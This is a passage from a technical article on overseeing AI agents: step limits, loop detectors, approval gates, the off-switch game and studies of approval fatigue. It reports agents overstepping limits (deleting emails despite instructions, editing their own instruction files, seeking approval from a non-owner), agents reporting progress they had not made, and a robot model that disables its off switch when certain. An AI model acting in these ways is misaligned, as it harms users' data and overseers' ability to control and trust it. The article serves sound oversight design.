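Six of the 74 findings were false alarms, because the projects did have limits. Some of these limits were hard to see, such as a default of three iterations that one project relied on. The paper recommends that frameworks set default budgets and apply them to the whole repeated path. It advises developers to set a step limit for every run, caps and timeouts for retries, and a maximum size for the history.

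### Long tasks

The main objection to hard limits is that they cut off useful work. GitHub recommends autopilot particularly for large tasks that need long sessions, and LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* says that a complex graph can reach the default limit without being in a loop. A limit that suits a short question may end a long programming job before the agent has changed any code.

Raising the cap is the simplest answer, but it can greatly increase the number of tokens the agent reads. In *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?*, UK59 asked how to get past LangGraph's limit of 25 super-steps, and another user suggested 50. With separate nodes for the model and its tools, each step takes two super-steps, so this change raises the limit from about 12 steps to 25. By the formula above, the most the agent can read rises from 156,000 tokens to 650,000. LangChain's own example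 uses a limit of 1,000 super-steps, or about 500 steps. If the harness could resend the whole history each time, the agent would read about 250 million tokens.

Dividing the task and giving each part its own limit is usually better. Suppose a job needs 100 steps and can be split into ten parts of ten steps, each starting with an empty history. Each part reads 110,000 tokens, for a total of 1.1 million instead of 10.1 million, plus a little more for passing results between agents. If one part gets stuck in a loop, it can waste only the tokens within its own limit.

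The parts of a job can have different limits. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create* describes a program that sets an agent's turn limit based on the complexity of the task, the speed of the model and the time allowed. The caller can replace this estimate with an exact number. The whole job also needs a limit, because an agent that decides how to divide its work can keep adding parts.

A limit does less harm if the harness saves the agent's work before ending the run. On LangChain's forum, nirgi complains in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* that the error at the limit discards the partial response. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* suggests counting the remaining steps so that the agent can return what it has before it reaches the limit. OpenAI's SDK lets the developer replace the error with a prepared final message. A cap of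 30 steps would have prevented most of the roughly 300 actions GPT-5.5 spent verifying an answer it had already recorded, but the run would have produced a result only if the harness had saved that answer.

Saved state also lets a run continue later. Anthropic's SDK returns a session ID even when a limit ends the run, and resuming that session restores the full earlier context. This is useful after a productive run, but after a loop it may restore the repetitive record that kept the agent looping. In that case, it is safer to start a new session with the saved files and a short list of what the agent has already tried.

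The harness can also pause at the limit and ask a person for more budget. In LangGraph, a run can wait at an *interrupt* and resume when it receives an answer. The request should include what the agent has finished since the last request, what it has spent and what the extension could cost. An extension of 25 steps costs more later in a run. Under the formula's assumptions, the agent reads 650,000 tokens in the first 25 steps and 5.65 million in an extension from step 100 to step 125.

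If nobody answers, the run should stay paused. A script that restarts the agent whenever it reaches its cap would remove the limit, because each new run starts counting from zero. The `thread_limit` setting in LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* prevents this by limiting the total number of model calls across all runs in a thread, but it is off by default.

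## Checking whether the agent is still making progress

A *progress check* tests, during the task, whether recent steps have changed anything that matters to the goal. A hard limit, by contrast, ends a loop only when the run reaches that limit. In the invented run, the agent had completed two cycles of creating, analysing and deleting by step 6, but a limit of 25 steps would have let it continue for another 19. A lower limit would end the loop sooner, but it would also cut off runs that were going well.

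Caps also do little about wasted steps in runs that succeed. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured when coding agents first produced a correct patch (a code change that fixes the fault). In the main settings, a median of 35 to 60 per cent of the steps in solved runs came after that point, mostly for verification and exploration. Only 1 to 4 per cent of solved runs reached a step or context limit. Some of the extra steps were necessary, because an agent has to test a patch to know it works, but later edits sometimes broke the fix.

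### Five rules, from simplest to most demanding

Let a_t be the action at step t and s_t the state of the folder after it. The simplest rule looks for the same action n times in a row:

flag if a_t = a_(t−1) = … = a_(t−n+1).

One way to detect a loop is to count how many times in a row an agent takes the same action. Two actions are the same if they use the same tool with exactly the same arguments (details such as a file name or search terms), so reading the next page of a long file resets the count. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a threshold of five identical actions. This detects an agent that keeps repeating a failed command, but not one that cycles through create, analyse and delete. Even a threshold of three would miss that cycle, because each action differs from the one before it.

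To catch that cycle, the harness can compare blocks of actions. For a pattern of p actions:

flag if a_(t−k) = a_(t−k−p) for every k from 0 to p − 1.

The rule fires when the last p actions match the p actions before them. If the harness tries p = 2, 3 and 4, the invented run matches at p = 3 after step 6, as long as the comparison includes the file name but not the text of the draft. If the agent names its drafts report-1, report-2 and so on, the rule never fires. Comparing only tool names would restore the match, but would also flag an agent that reads, edits and tests one file after another.

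The harness can also ignore the actions and look at their effects. After each step it computes a hash of the folder, a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes, and applies this rule:

flag if s_t ≠ s_(t−1) and s_t = s_i for some i < t − 1.

The first condition exempts actions that only read. The rule fires after step 3, when the first deletion leaves the folder empty again, as it was at the start. Deleting one bad draft can be sensible, so the harness might wait until the folder returns to that state a second time, after step 6. An agent whose clicks miss their button never changes the state. Counting steps without any change would catch this, but the threshold has to be high enough for an agent that needs to read forty files.

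The hash must leave out anything that changes by itself. If a log file in the folder gains a line at every step, no two states ever match. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a similar precaution for command results, where the detector ignores the command's duration, process number, session ID and working directory.

A score of progress towards the goal, g_t, requires more preparation. Suppose the report earns one point for existing, one for including all twelve monthly figures and one for being no longer than three pages. The two-page draft lacks some figures and the ten-page draft is too long, so each scores 2, and every deletion brings the score back to 0. The rule compares the best score so far with the best score N steps earlier:

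flag if max(g_1, …, g_t) = max(g_1, …, g_(t−N)).

With N = 5, the check fires after step 6. Comparing each step only with the previous one would not work, because every new draft would count as an improvement from 0 to 2.

The score should measure progress rather than activity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests counting passing tests, completed subtasks or changed lines of code. Changed lines are a poor measure, because an agent that keeps writing and deleting the same file changes many lines without making progress. The score should also come from outside the agent, because agents sometimes report progress they haven't made. The design in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) puts the evaluator in a separate process that checks real-world signals directly. If the evaluator rejects the work, it writes a rejection that the agent has to read at the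 start of the next cycle.

The most demanding check uses a second model as a judge:

flag if the judge answers "stuck" with high confidence.

*TokenEconomizer* (2026) calls its judge only after a simple rule has fired. The judge receives some counts and the last 24 actions, but neither the task nor the contents of any file. It is instructed to decide whether the agent is repeating the same failure or still narrowing the problem, and to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress. The short digest keeps the call cheap but can leave out evidence the judge needs. In the invented run, the comments "too thin" and "too long" are in a file, so this judge would not receive them.

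*Wink*, the system that Nanda and colleagues tested at Meta, instead has a model inspect every run at fixed intervals. *Cadence* (2026) objects that this gives a healthy agent as much supervision as a stuck one. It also notes that rules depend on the names of an agent's actions and need adjusting for each new agent.

The table shows when the first four rules fire on the nine steps of the invented run. The judge has no fixed answer.

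| Rule | Same file names each round | New file names each round | Same names, plus a growing log file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action three times in a row | Never | Never | Never |
| Pattern of two to four actions repeated | After step 6 | Never | After step 6 |
| Return to an earlier folder state | After step 3 | After step 3 | Never |
| Best score unchanged for five steps | After step 6 | After step 6 | After step 6 |

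### Detectors in OpenHands, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a detector that is on by default. OpenHands' *Stuck Detector* lists five patterns, which it looks for in the history since the user's last message:

- the same action with the same result, at least four times
- the same action ending in an error, at least three times
- three or more messages from the agent in a row, without user input or meaningful progress
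- two action-and-result pairs that alternate for at least six cycles
- repeated errors because the context window is full

When a pattern matches, the software can halt the run or take corrective action. None of the five patterns matches the invented run, because the alternating rule covers two actions and the run's cycle has three. The detector compares the model's stated thought as well as its action, so it may miss a model that repeats a command but words its reasoning differently each time.

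Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, also has loop detection on by default. Its settings page lists a Gemini 3 Flash model for loop detection and a Gemini 3 Pro model for a "double-check", but gives no thresholds. koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, a third-party program modelled on Gemini CLI's approach, looks for identical calls in a row. It adds a message telling the model to take a step back the first time it detects a loop, and stops the run the second time. Its developers write that Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection and "trust the model".

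OpenClaw, which ran the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, leaves its main loop detector off by default. Its documentation similarly recommends the detector for smaller models because flagship models "rarely" need it. When on, the detector warns after 10 repeats and blocks after 20 if the results are also identical. A general cut-off applies after 30 calls without progress.

A second OpenClaw check is on by default. After the software shortens an overfull history, it checks the next three calls and aborts the run if all three are the same call with the same result. Checking at this point makes sense because Qwen3-8B looped about twice as often when the harness summarised its history. The main detector is set to "false" by default, which leaves the second check on, but a user who explicitly writes "false" in the configuration file turns off both.

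### CANDID: rules first, then the model's confirmation

Few of these detectors come with evidence that using them improves results. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) tested a detector together with a recovery method. Their agents operate a desktop computer through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, using small open models that can run on a local machine.

The harness checks each action before executing it. It compares the proposed action with the last five, and flags it in any of these cases:

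- At least two recent actions were of the same type and aimed at nearly the same spot (coordinates within 80).
- The agent proposes to scroll or wait, and has done so at least twice recently.
- The agent proposes to type the same text or press the same keys for at least the third time.
- The model's last two replies were identical, and a recent action was of the same type.
- The action would complete a repeating pattern of two to four actions. For this rule the harness looks back at least eight actions.

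When a rule raises a flag, the harness gives the same model the task, the current screenshot, the recent steps and the proposed action, and prompts it to check whether the agent is in a loop. The prompt omits which rule fired to avoid biasing the answer. If the answer indicates neither a loop nor a need to switch strategy, the original action goes ahead.

If the model confirms the loop, the harness has it propose four more actions. For the Qwen models, the harness raises the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 to make these actions more varied. It removes any that repeat the loop or end the task, and the model picks from the rest. If none are left, the harness runs the original action.

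CANDID also tries to keep the agent from finishing too early. When the model proposes to finish, the harness samples four more actions and accepts the ending only if all of them agree. When Lee and Choi used loop recovery alone on the larger Qwen model, the agent stopped looping in some runs but declared success too early instead.

The main experiment used 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop jobs, and averaged five trials. Each model got only the parts of CANDID that a preliminary test suggested would help it. These are the success rates in per cent, without and with CANDID:

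| Model | Parts used | Limit of 50 steps | Limit of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Loop recovery | 32.8 → 34.8 | 33.4 → 35.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Both | 35.3 → 38.8 | 35.4 → 39.7 |
| OpenCUA-7B | Check before finishing | 27.2 → 31.1 | 26.1 → 30.6 |

The first row is the best evidence about loops, because that model used only loop recovery. It gained two percentage points, while trials of the same set-up had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 points. The effect is probably real but small. Doubling the step limit without CANDID helped less, and OpenCUA-7B did slightly worse with more steps.

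On a second benchmark, WindowsAgentArena, CANDID raised the larger Qwen model's score by 3.2 points and the smaller one's by 1.3, with a single trial for each. On OSWorld with 50 steps, it increased the larger model's time per task by about 10 per cent, from 359 to 396 seconds.

Lee and Choi could not measure false alarms directly, because OSWorld does not label which steps belong to a real loop. With the larger Qwen model, loop recovery triggered on 2,496 of 9,371 steps and changed the action in 1,426 of them. It changed at least one action in 174 tasks, and 148 of these (85 per cent) failed. Agents loop mostly on tasks they would fail anyway, so this failure rate is not a false-alarm rate.

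In a test of the thresholds, the smaller model's success rate fell to 33.0 per cent, almost what it had been without CANDID, when two occurrences were enough for a flag instead of three. This is probably because flagging at the second occurrence interrupts a lot of useful repetition. Requiring four or five occurrences gave hardly any different results than requiring three.

One of the paper's examples may be a false alarm. While installing Miniconda, an agent repeatedly pressed Enter to page through the licence. The rules flagged this, the model confirmed a loop, and the harness had the agent type "n" instead. But this is a normal way to get through a long licence, and typing "n" at the wrong moment could decline the licence. The example does not include the outcome of the installation.

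### False alarms and missed loops

Even a good detector will produce many false alarms if loops are rare. Nanda and colleagues' model flagged about 5 per cent of coding runs as loops. Suppose that 52 of 1,000 runs loop, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the healthy runs. It would raise about 47 correct alarms and 47 false ones, so stopping the run at every alarm would end as many healthy runs as stuck ones.

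Agents often repeat an action because they are waiting for a server. An agent that asks four times whether a build has finished, and gets "still running" each time, matches the first OpenHands pattern. OpenClaw has a separate rule for tools that poll in this way. A simpler solution is a single wait command that returns when the build finishes or a timeout expires, so the agent doesn't have to keep checking.

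Rerunning tests after a change is also legitimate. A rule that counts identical actions in a row won't flag it, because an edit separates the test runs, but a rule that looks for repeating patterns may flag the alternating edits and tests. Comparing results as well as actions prevents most of these false alarms. For example, if the number of failing tests falls from twelve to seven, the two rounds no longer match.

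Legitimate retries are harder to recognise. In *Too aggressive loop detection*, a Cursor user describes an agent trying to click a button that was beyond the edge of the page. The agent was working around the problem when Cursor reported a loop and offered to restart or resume. The user chose to resume, and the detector soon fired again. Repetitive data can also set off a detector that looks at text. According to *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, another thread on Cursor's forum, the editor cut off a correct answer because it contained an internet address written in binary, with a long run of zeros. Cursor's support staff agreed that this looked like a false positive.

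A check can also miss loops if it compares actions too exactly. For example, an agent can search for "office energy costs", then "energy costs of offices", and get the same pages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests turning each action into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flagging consecutive actions with a similarity above 0.95. This would catch the rephrased search, but it could also flag an agent reading successive pages of one document.

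Comparing states doesn't work when a file grows at every step, because the folder never returns to an earlier state. If an agent keeps adding paragraphs that repeat what the report already contains, only a score or a judge is likely to detect it. Any rule that looks for identical actions would also have missed the nine-day conversation between Ash and Flux, since each message differed from the last. Lee and Choi acknowledge that their detector can miss long or irregular cycles.

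No single rule covers all these cases, so it is reasonable to combine an exact rule that has a high threshold, a comparison of states and, where the task allows, a score. The first response should be milder when the alarm is less certain.

### What to do once the harness has found a loop

The mildest response is a message to the agent. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) uses a message with two parts, a notice that the same attempt has produced the same failure and an instruction to take a different action. *AgentTether* (2026) appends its correction to the result of the latest action, so the model receives it just before its next decision. A message adds little overhead and does little harm if the alarm is false.

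Warning an agent that it is in a loop does little good with small models. Lee and Choi gave Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B a written warning whenever a check found a loop, but the agent repeated the exact action anyway in 61.5 per cent of cases. The warnings raised its success rate only from 35.3 to 37.0 per cent. The success rate was 35.8 per cent when the warnings were combined with a written check before finishing, and 38.8 per cent with CANDID, which removes the repeated action from the agent's choices.

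Intervening all the time is worse than not intervening. When the harness sampled several actions at every step, even when no rule had fired, success fell to 23.5 per cent. Lee and Choi expect written feedback to work better with large commercial models, but they did not test any.

If the loop continues, the harness can restart the agent with a fresh context containing the goal, the saved files and a short summary of the failed attempts. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports runs that repeated a successful tool call, in some cases for 37 hours. The same prompt finished within seconds when the user ran it again a few minutes later.

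That is one person's experience, and larger samples suggest that a restart alone often fails. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) analyzes repeated attempts at the same programming tasks and measures how strongly outcomes cluster by task, from 0 (one attempt's outcome doesn't help predict the next) to 1 (all attempts at a task end alike). Its four combinations of agent and model scored between 0.71 and 0.82, so an agent that failed a task once will probably fail it again unless something changes. These figures cover all runs, not only those with loops, and they don't show how much adding a summary of failed attempts would help.

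The next thing to change is the model. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* describes a setting that runs the next turn on a stronger model and then switches back to the cheaper one. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, gives no success rates for this. A stronger model can still get caught in a loop that is already in the record, as QwQ-32B did, so the new model should receive the summary instead of the whole record.

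The harness needs a rule for when to stop trying to fix a loop. OpenRouter warns that if the harness blocks a repeated call but never stops the run, the model can keep requesting the blocked call until some other limit ends the run. A reasonable maximum is one message, one fresh start and one change of model, each with its own small step limit. If the agent is still stuck after that, the harness pauses and hands the problem to a person.

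Some loops should go to a person immediately, because nothing the agent does can end them. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added twelve kinds of realistic obstacle to programming tasks that agents could otherwise solve, and collected 19,371 runs from eight leading models. In nearly every run that needed outside help, the agent found enough evidence of this, usually within a few steps, but a third of these runs still continued until the budget was gone. All the unsafe requests detected came after the agent had this evidence, so the delay was risky as well as wasteful.

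A missing password or permission is therefore a reason to skip the message, the fresh start and the stronger model. Waiting for the agent to ask is not enough, and neither is its report when it does. The agents in the study reliably named the obstacle, but often left out how far they had got and what they had tested. The harness can add both from its own log. (What else the person needs to know is part of "Deciding when the agent must ask a person".)

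## Deciding when the agent must ask a person

An agent that is still stuck after a message, a fresh start and a stronger model needs a person's help. A person may also need to step in when a run is going well, such as before the agent deletes the only copy of a file. An *intervention trigger* is a condition, set before the run, that pauses the agent and hands the decision to a person. That person receives an *approval prompt*, a question they can answer by allowing, refusing or redirecting the action.

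### Six triggers and who can check them

Some triggers depend on facts that ordinary software can read, such as a folder path or a sum of money. Others depend on what the instructions mean, which a language model or a person must judge.

| Trigger | Who can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An irreversible action | The harness, from a list of commands and tools | A deletion inside a script |
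| An action outside the stated scope | The harness for folders, accounts and web addresses; only a model for the purpose of the task | An unwanted action in a permitted folder |
| Spending above a threshold | The harness | Costs that aren't on the model bill, such as a rented server |
| A detected loop | The harness | Loops whose wording keeps changing |
| Conflicting instructions | Only a model | A conflict that the model settles without mentioning it |
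| The agent's own uncertainty | Only the model | Confident mistakes |

To catch some of the agent's uncertainty, the harness can sample several answers to the same prompt and pause if they disagree, much as CANDID did before it let an agent finish. This check won't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

The harness can't check for the problem that most often makes people step in. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-five per cent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 per cent because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34 per cent said they intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

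Of the developers, 65 per cent also wanted agents to check in when changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent when instructions were ambiguous. A harness can detect production code by its location, but it can't detect an ambiguous instruction. It therefore makes sense to build the first four triggers into the harness and to prompt the model to raise the other two.

### An instruction in the prompt and a gate in the harness

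A prompt instruction such as "Ask before you delete anything" makes the model more likely to ask, but if the model outputs a delete command anyway, the harness runs it. A gate is a rule in the harness that holds the command until a person answers, whatever the model outputs.

The agent that deleted hundreds of a Meta researcher's emails did so even though she had told it to "confirm before acting" (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Such an instruction can also disappear when the harness shortens the history, and sometimes the agent can change it. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents could edit the files that held their own operating instructions.

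*Hedwig* (2026), which tested how coding agents adapt to a developer's preferences, shows the difference between the two. The researchers ran Claude Code with a file of instructions to ask before certain changes, with a file of instructions to proceed, and with no file. They excluded the harness's own "Allow this Edit?" prompts from the comparison because those appeared at every tool call regardless of the file.

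An agent can usually write to the project folder, so a setting in that folder shouldn't be able to turn off the approval gate. Otherwise, the agent could disable the gate itself. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a project's settings select the mode without permission checks, Claude Code uses manual approval instead.

### The off-switch game

A gate makes an agent ask a person even when asking doesn't serve its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an agent would do better by choosing to ask.

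In their model, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot's goal is to get the person as much value as possible, and it has three options:

- act at once without the person's consent, which is worth E[U], the average of U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off

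A person who always judges correctly allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so the same is true of the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

So asking is never worse than the better of the other two options. The advantage of asking is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0]·P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·P(U < 0)}.

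Asking lets the robot avoid the expected loss from bad actions if it would otherwise act, and gain the expected value of good ones if it would otherwise switch itself off. Δ, the gain from asking, is above zero whenever the robot thinks that good and bad actions are both possible.

This result needs strong assumptions. The robot must be pursuing the person's interests, and the person must know what the action is worth and answer correctly. Asking must have no drawbacks. The result also assumes that there is only one decision and that the person's answer is the robot's only source of information about U.

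The paper itself relaxes the assumption of a perfect person. Its example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. To model ordinary mistakes, it supposes that the person allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable person. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking becomes

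Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty if the person is more likely to allow better actions. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. A robot that is certain of U will defer only to a person who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the person is imperfect, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain.

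This formula describes a person who errs mainly when little is at stake, but tired reviewers who click through approval prompts allow nearly everything, good and bad. For a reviewer who allows 30 per cent of actions that would lose 1,000, β must be about 1,180. With that β, the formula predicts that the same reviewer would allow an action that gains 10 only about half the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise further objections to their own work. They had not yet studied a series of decisions, which is the only setting where reviewers get tired. If the robot can learn about U in some other way, it may do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants keeps it willing to ask but makes it less useful, especially when it has many possible actions.

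A robot can also be wrongly certain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the robot's estimate of U as a subjective belief, and the argument for asking depends only on that belief. The agent at PocketOS treated the volume it deleted as part of a test system. An agent with that belief sees no possible loss, so it has no reason to ask. Today's agents also don't calculate E[U] before each command, so the theorem is better read as advice to designers than as a description of what language models do.

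### What asking is worth

Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.05, and that asking costs 1 in the reviewer's time. The units could be dollars. The agent has three options:

- act without asking: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5
- do nothing: 0
- ask a perfect reviewer: 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5

The reviewer may also approve a share q of the harmful cases. If they still approve all the good ones, asking is worth 8.5 − 50q:

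| Harmful cases the reviewer approves | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 |
| 17 per cent | 0 |
| 30 per cent | −6.5 |
| All | −41.5 |

If the reviewer approves 30 per cent of the harmful cases, asking is better than acting without asking but worse than doing nothing. Asking and doing nothing break even when the reviewer approves 17 per cent of the harmful cases. If the reviewer approves more than that, the harness should block the action.

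If the loss is 5, acting without asking is worth 9.5 − 0.25 = 9.25, more than the 8.5 from asking even a perfect reviewer. When the chance of harm is 5 per cent and asking reduces the value by 1, asking is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds 20.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. When the possible loss is 1,000, asking a perfect reviewer is better than acting if the chance of harm is above one in a thousand. For a permanent deletion of valuable data, few people could be sure the chance is lower than that.

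### How often people approve what they should refuse

In each of two experiments from 2026, reviewers approved far more than 17 per cent of the actions they should have refused.

Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required. One group of 34 people had to decide on every action, and they approved these seven 40 per cent of the time. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, though no real data was at stake. Going beyond the task isn't always harmful. Thirty of the 34 approved a phone call to the airport, which many users might welcome.

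A second group of 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. An "ask" rule doesn't help if the person then approves the action, and this group approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant brought to them. They blocked only 40 per cent of the seven actions, compared with 60 per cent in the group without rules.

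Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger experiment with an even worse result. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. These are company data, and Anthropic published them to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automatic check. In the worked example, asking a reviewer as unreliable as these testers would be worth −34.7.

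The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Security researchers call this decline *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each request as the requests add up. But the testers let most of the dangerous commands through even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the result. They were also working in an environment set up for the study, and people may be more careful with their own files.

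Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users would be right to approve 97 per cent of the commands if 97 per cent were safe. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents. A plan gives people more to disagree with, but the difference still suggests that they think more about a plan than about a single command.

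Independent surveys also find hasty approval, though they rely on self-reports. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (77 per cent) and over unexpected requests (64 per cent).

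Developers who review an agent's code carefully aren't necessarily as careful with its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be chance. Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who weren't (70 per cent against 43 per cent). One reason may be that heavy users hear about more incidents and face more prompts, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

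Some users end up turning off the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports fall into both groups. The "don't ask again" option has no limit, unlike AutoGPT's "y -N" option, which ended after N commands.

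### Asking less often

A harness that asks a person about every action can be less safe than one that asks only about the worst risks, if each question makes the person's next answer less careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modeling a reviewer who tires. Its result comes from a calculation on scored actions, not a study of people, so it supports the principle but doesn't establish how many questions a harness should ask.

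Irreversibility is a good criterion for deciding when the agent should ask, because irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's programming interface, and classified 0.8 per cent of them as irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask twice in 250 actions. These are also company data, and Claude classified the calls, often with little information about the system around the agent.

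In the same study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary. A person who is watching can stop a loop or correct a wrong approach, but watching would not have saved Craig's files or the PocketOS database.

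Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most approval prompts with a second model. It became the default on several plans in August 2026 and later on all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works:

1. The harness lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since the user can reverse such edits with version control.
2. For other actions, such as running shell commands, a second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous.
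3. The second model first gives a quick yes or no. If it flags the action, it reasons about it at more length before deciding.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the harness hands over to a person. If the run has no user interface, the harness ends it.

The default rules cover irreversible losses, credentials that the user didn't provide for the task, and changes to things the agent didn't create. In Anthropic's tests, the full check blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, it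 treated a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent). The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so a hurried reviewer would have added almost nothing to the automatic check. Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant questions, but notes that it would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

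Even if a filter catches every action the user didn't request, a person must still decide whether to reject them. In Yan's third group, an automatic reviewer passed all seven unrequested actions and only three others to the participants. They approved 46 per cent of the seven, slightly more than the group that had to decide on all 18 actions did. Asking people about fewer actions therefore did not improve their decisions in these sessions, which lasted about 11 minutes.

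### Agents that don't know when to ask

An agent that recognised its own limits would need fewer approval gates. *Agents of Chaos* describes this ability using Mirsky's 2025 scale of autonomy, which runs from L0 (no autonomy) to L5 (full autonomy). An agent at L2 can carry out well-defined parts of a task by itself. An agent at L3 can also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a person before it causes trouble, rather than just getting stuck and waiting.

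In the paper, the researchers place their agents at L2 because the agents didn't reliably recognise when they should defer to their owners. Ash, for instance, listed the risks of its two endless background scripts but left them running. The placement is a judgement rather than a measurement, based on a few agents that the researchers were trying to break.

These agents often asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. But they asked at the wrong time or asked the wrong person. Ash, for example, got approval to wipe its email setup from someone who didn't own the account. A trigger therefore has to specify who may answer as well as when to ask.

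Other agents do somewhat better. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stops by itself, it most often does so to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and less often because it lacks credentials or access (12 per cent) or needs approval before an action (11 per cent). Anthropic cautions that these may not be the right moments to stop. Agents can also carry on without asking when only a person can help, as they did in the experiment with added obstacles. So although an agent's questions are useful, an action may be unsafe even if the agent doesn't ask about it.

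### What an approval prompt should contain

Suppose the agent from the invented run wants to delete its second draft and has written a script to do so. A bad prompt would be:

> Run `python3 cleanup.py`?
>
> Yes / Yes, and don't ask again / No

The reviewer can't tell that this is a deletion, let alone what it will delete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives a similar example, a routine-looking command to run a setup script, where approval covers whatever code the script contains. A better prompt would be:

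> Permanently delete 2 files from /home/mara/energy-report?
>
> - report-2.docx (10 pages, changed today at 14:05)
> - comments-2.txt (1 page, changed today at 14:07)
>
> This can't be undone. The harness found no backup of either file. You asked for a report and did not ask for any deletions.
>
> A. Keep both files and start a new draft beside them
>
> B. Move both files to the archive folder, where you can restore them
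>
> C. Delete both files permanently
>
> D. Refuse, and don't let the agent propose deletions again in this task
>
> If you don't answer by 18:00, the files will stay where they are and the run will stay paused.

The prompt should name the exact action and its target. The harness should work out the target itself, after filling in any placeholders and following any links, because the agent's description may be wrong. The prompt "delete everything on drive D:" might have helped the Antigravity user, while "clear the cache" would not have. If the files change before the person answers, the harness should ask again.

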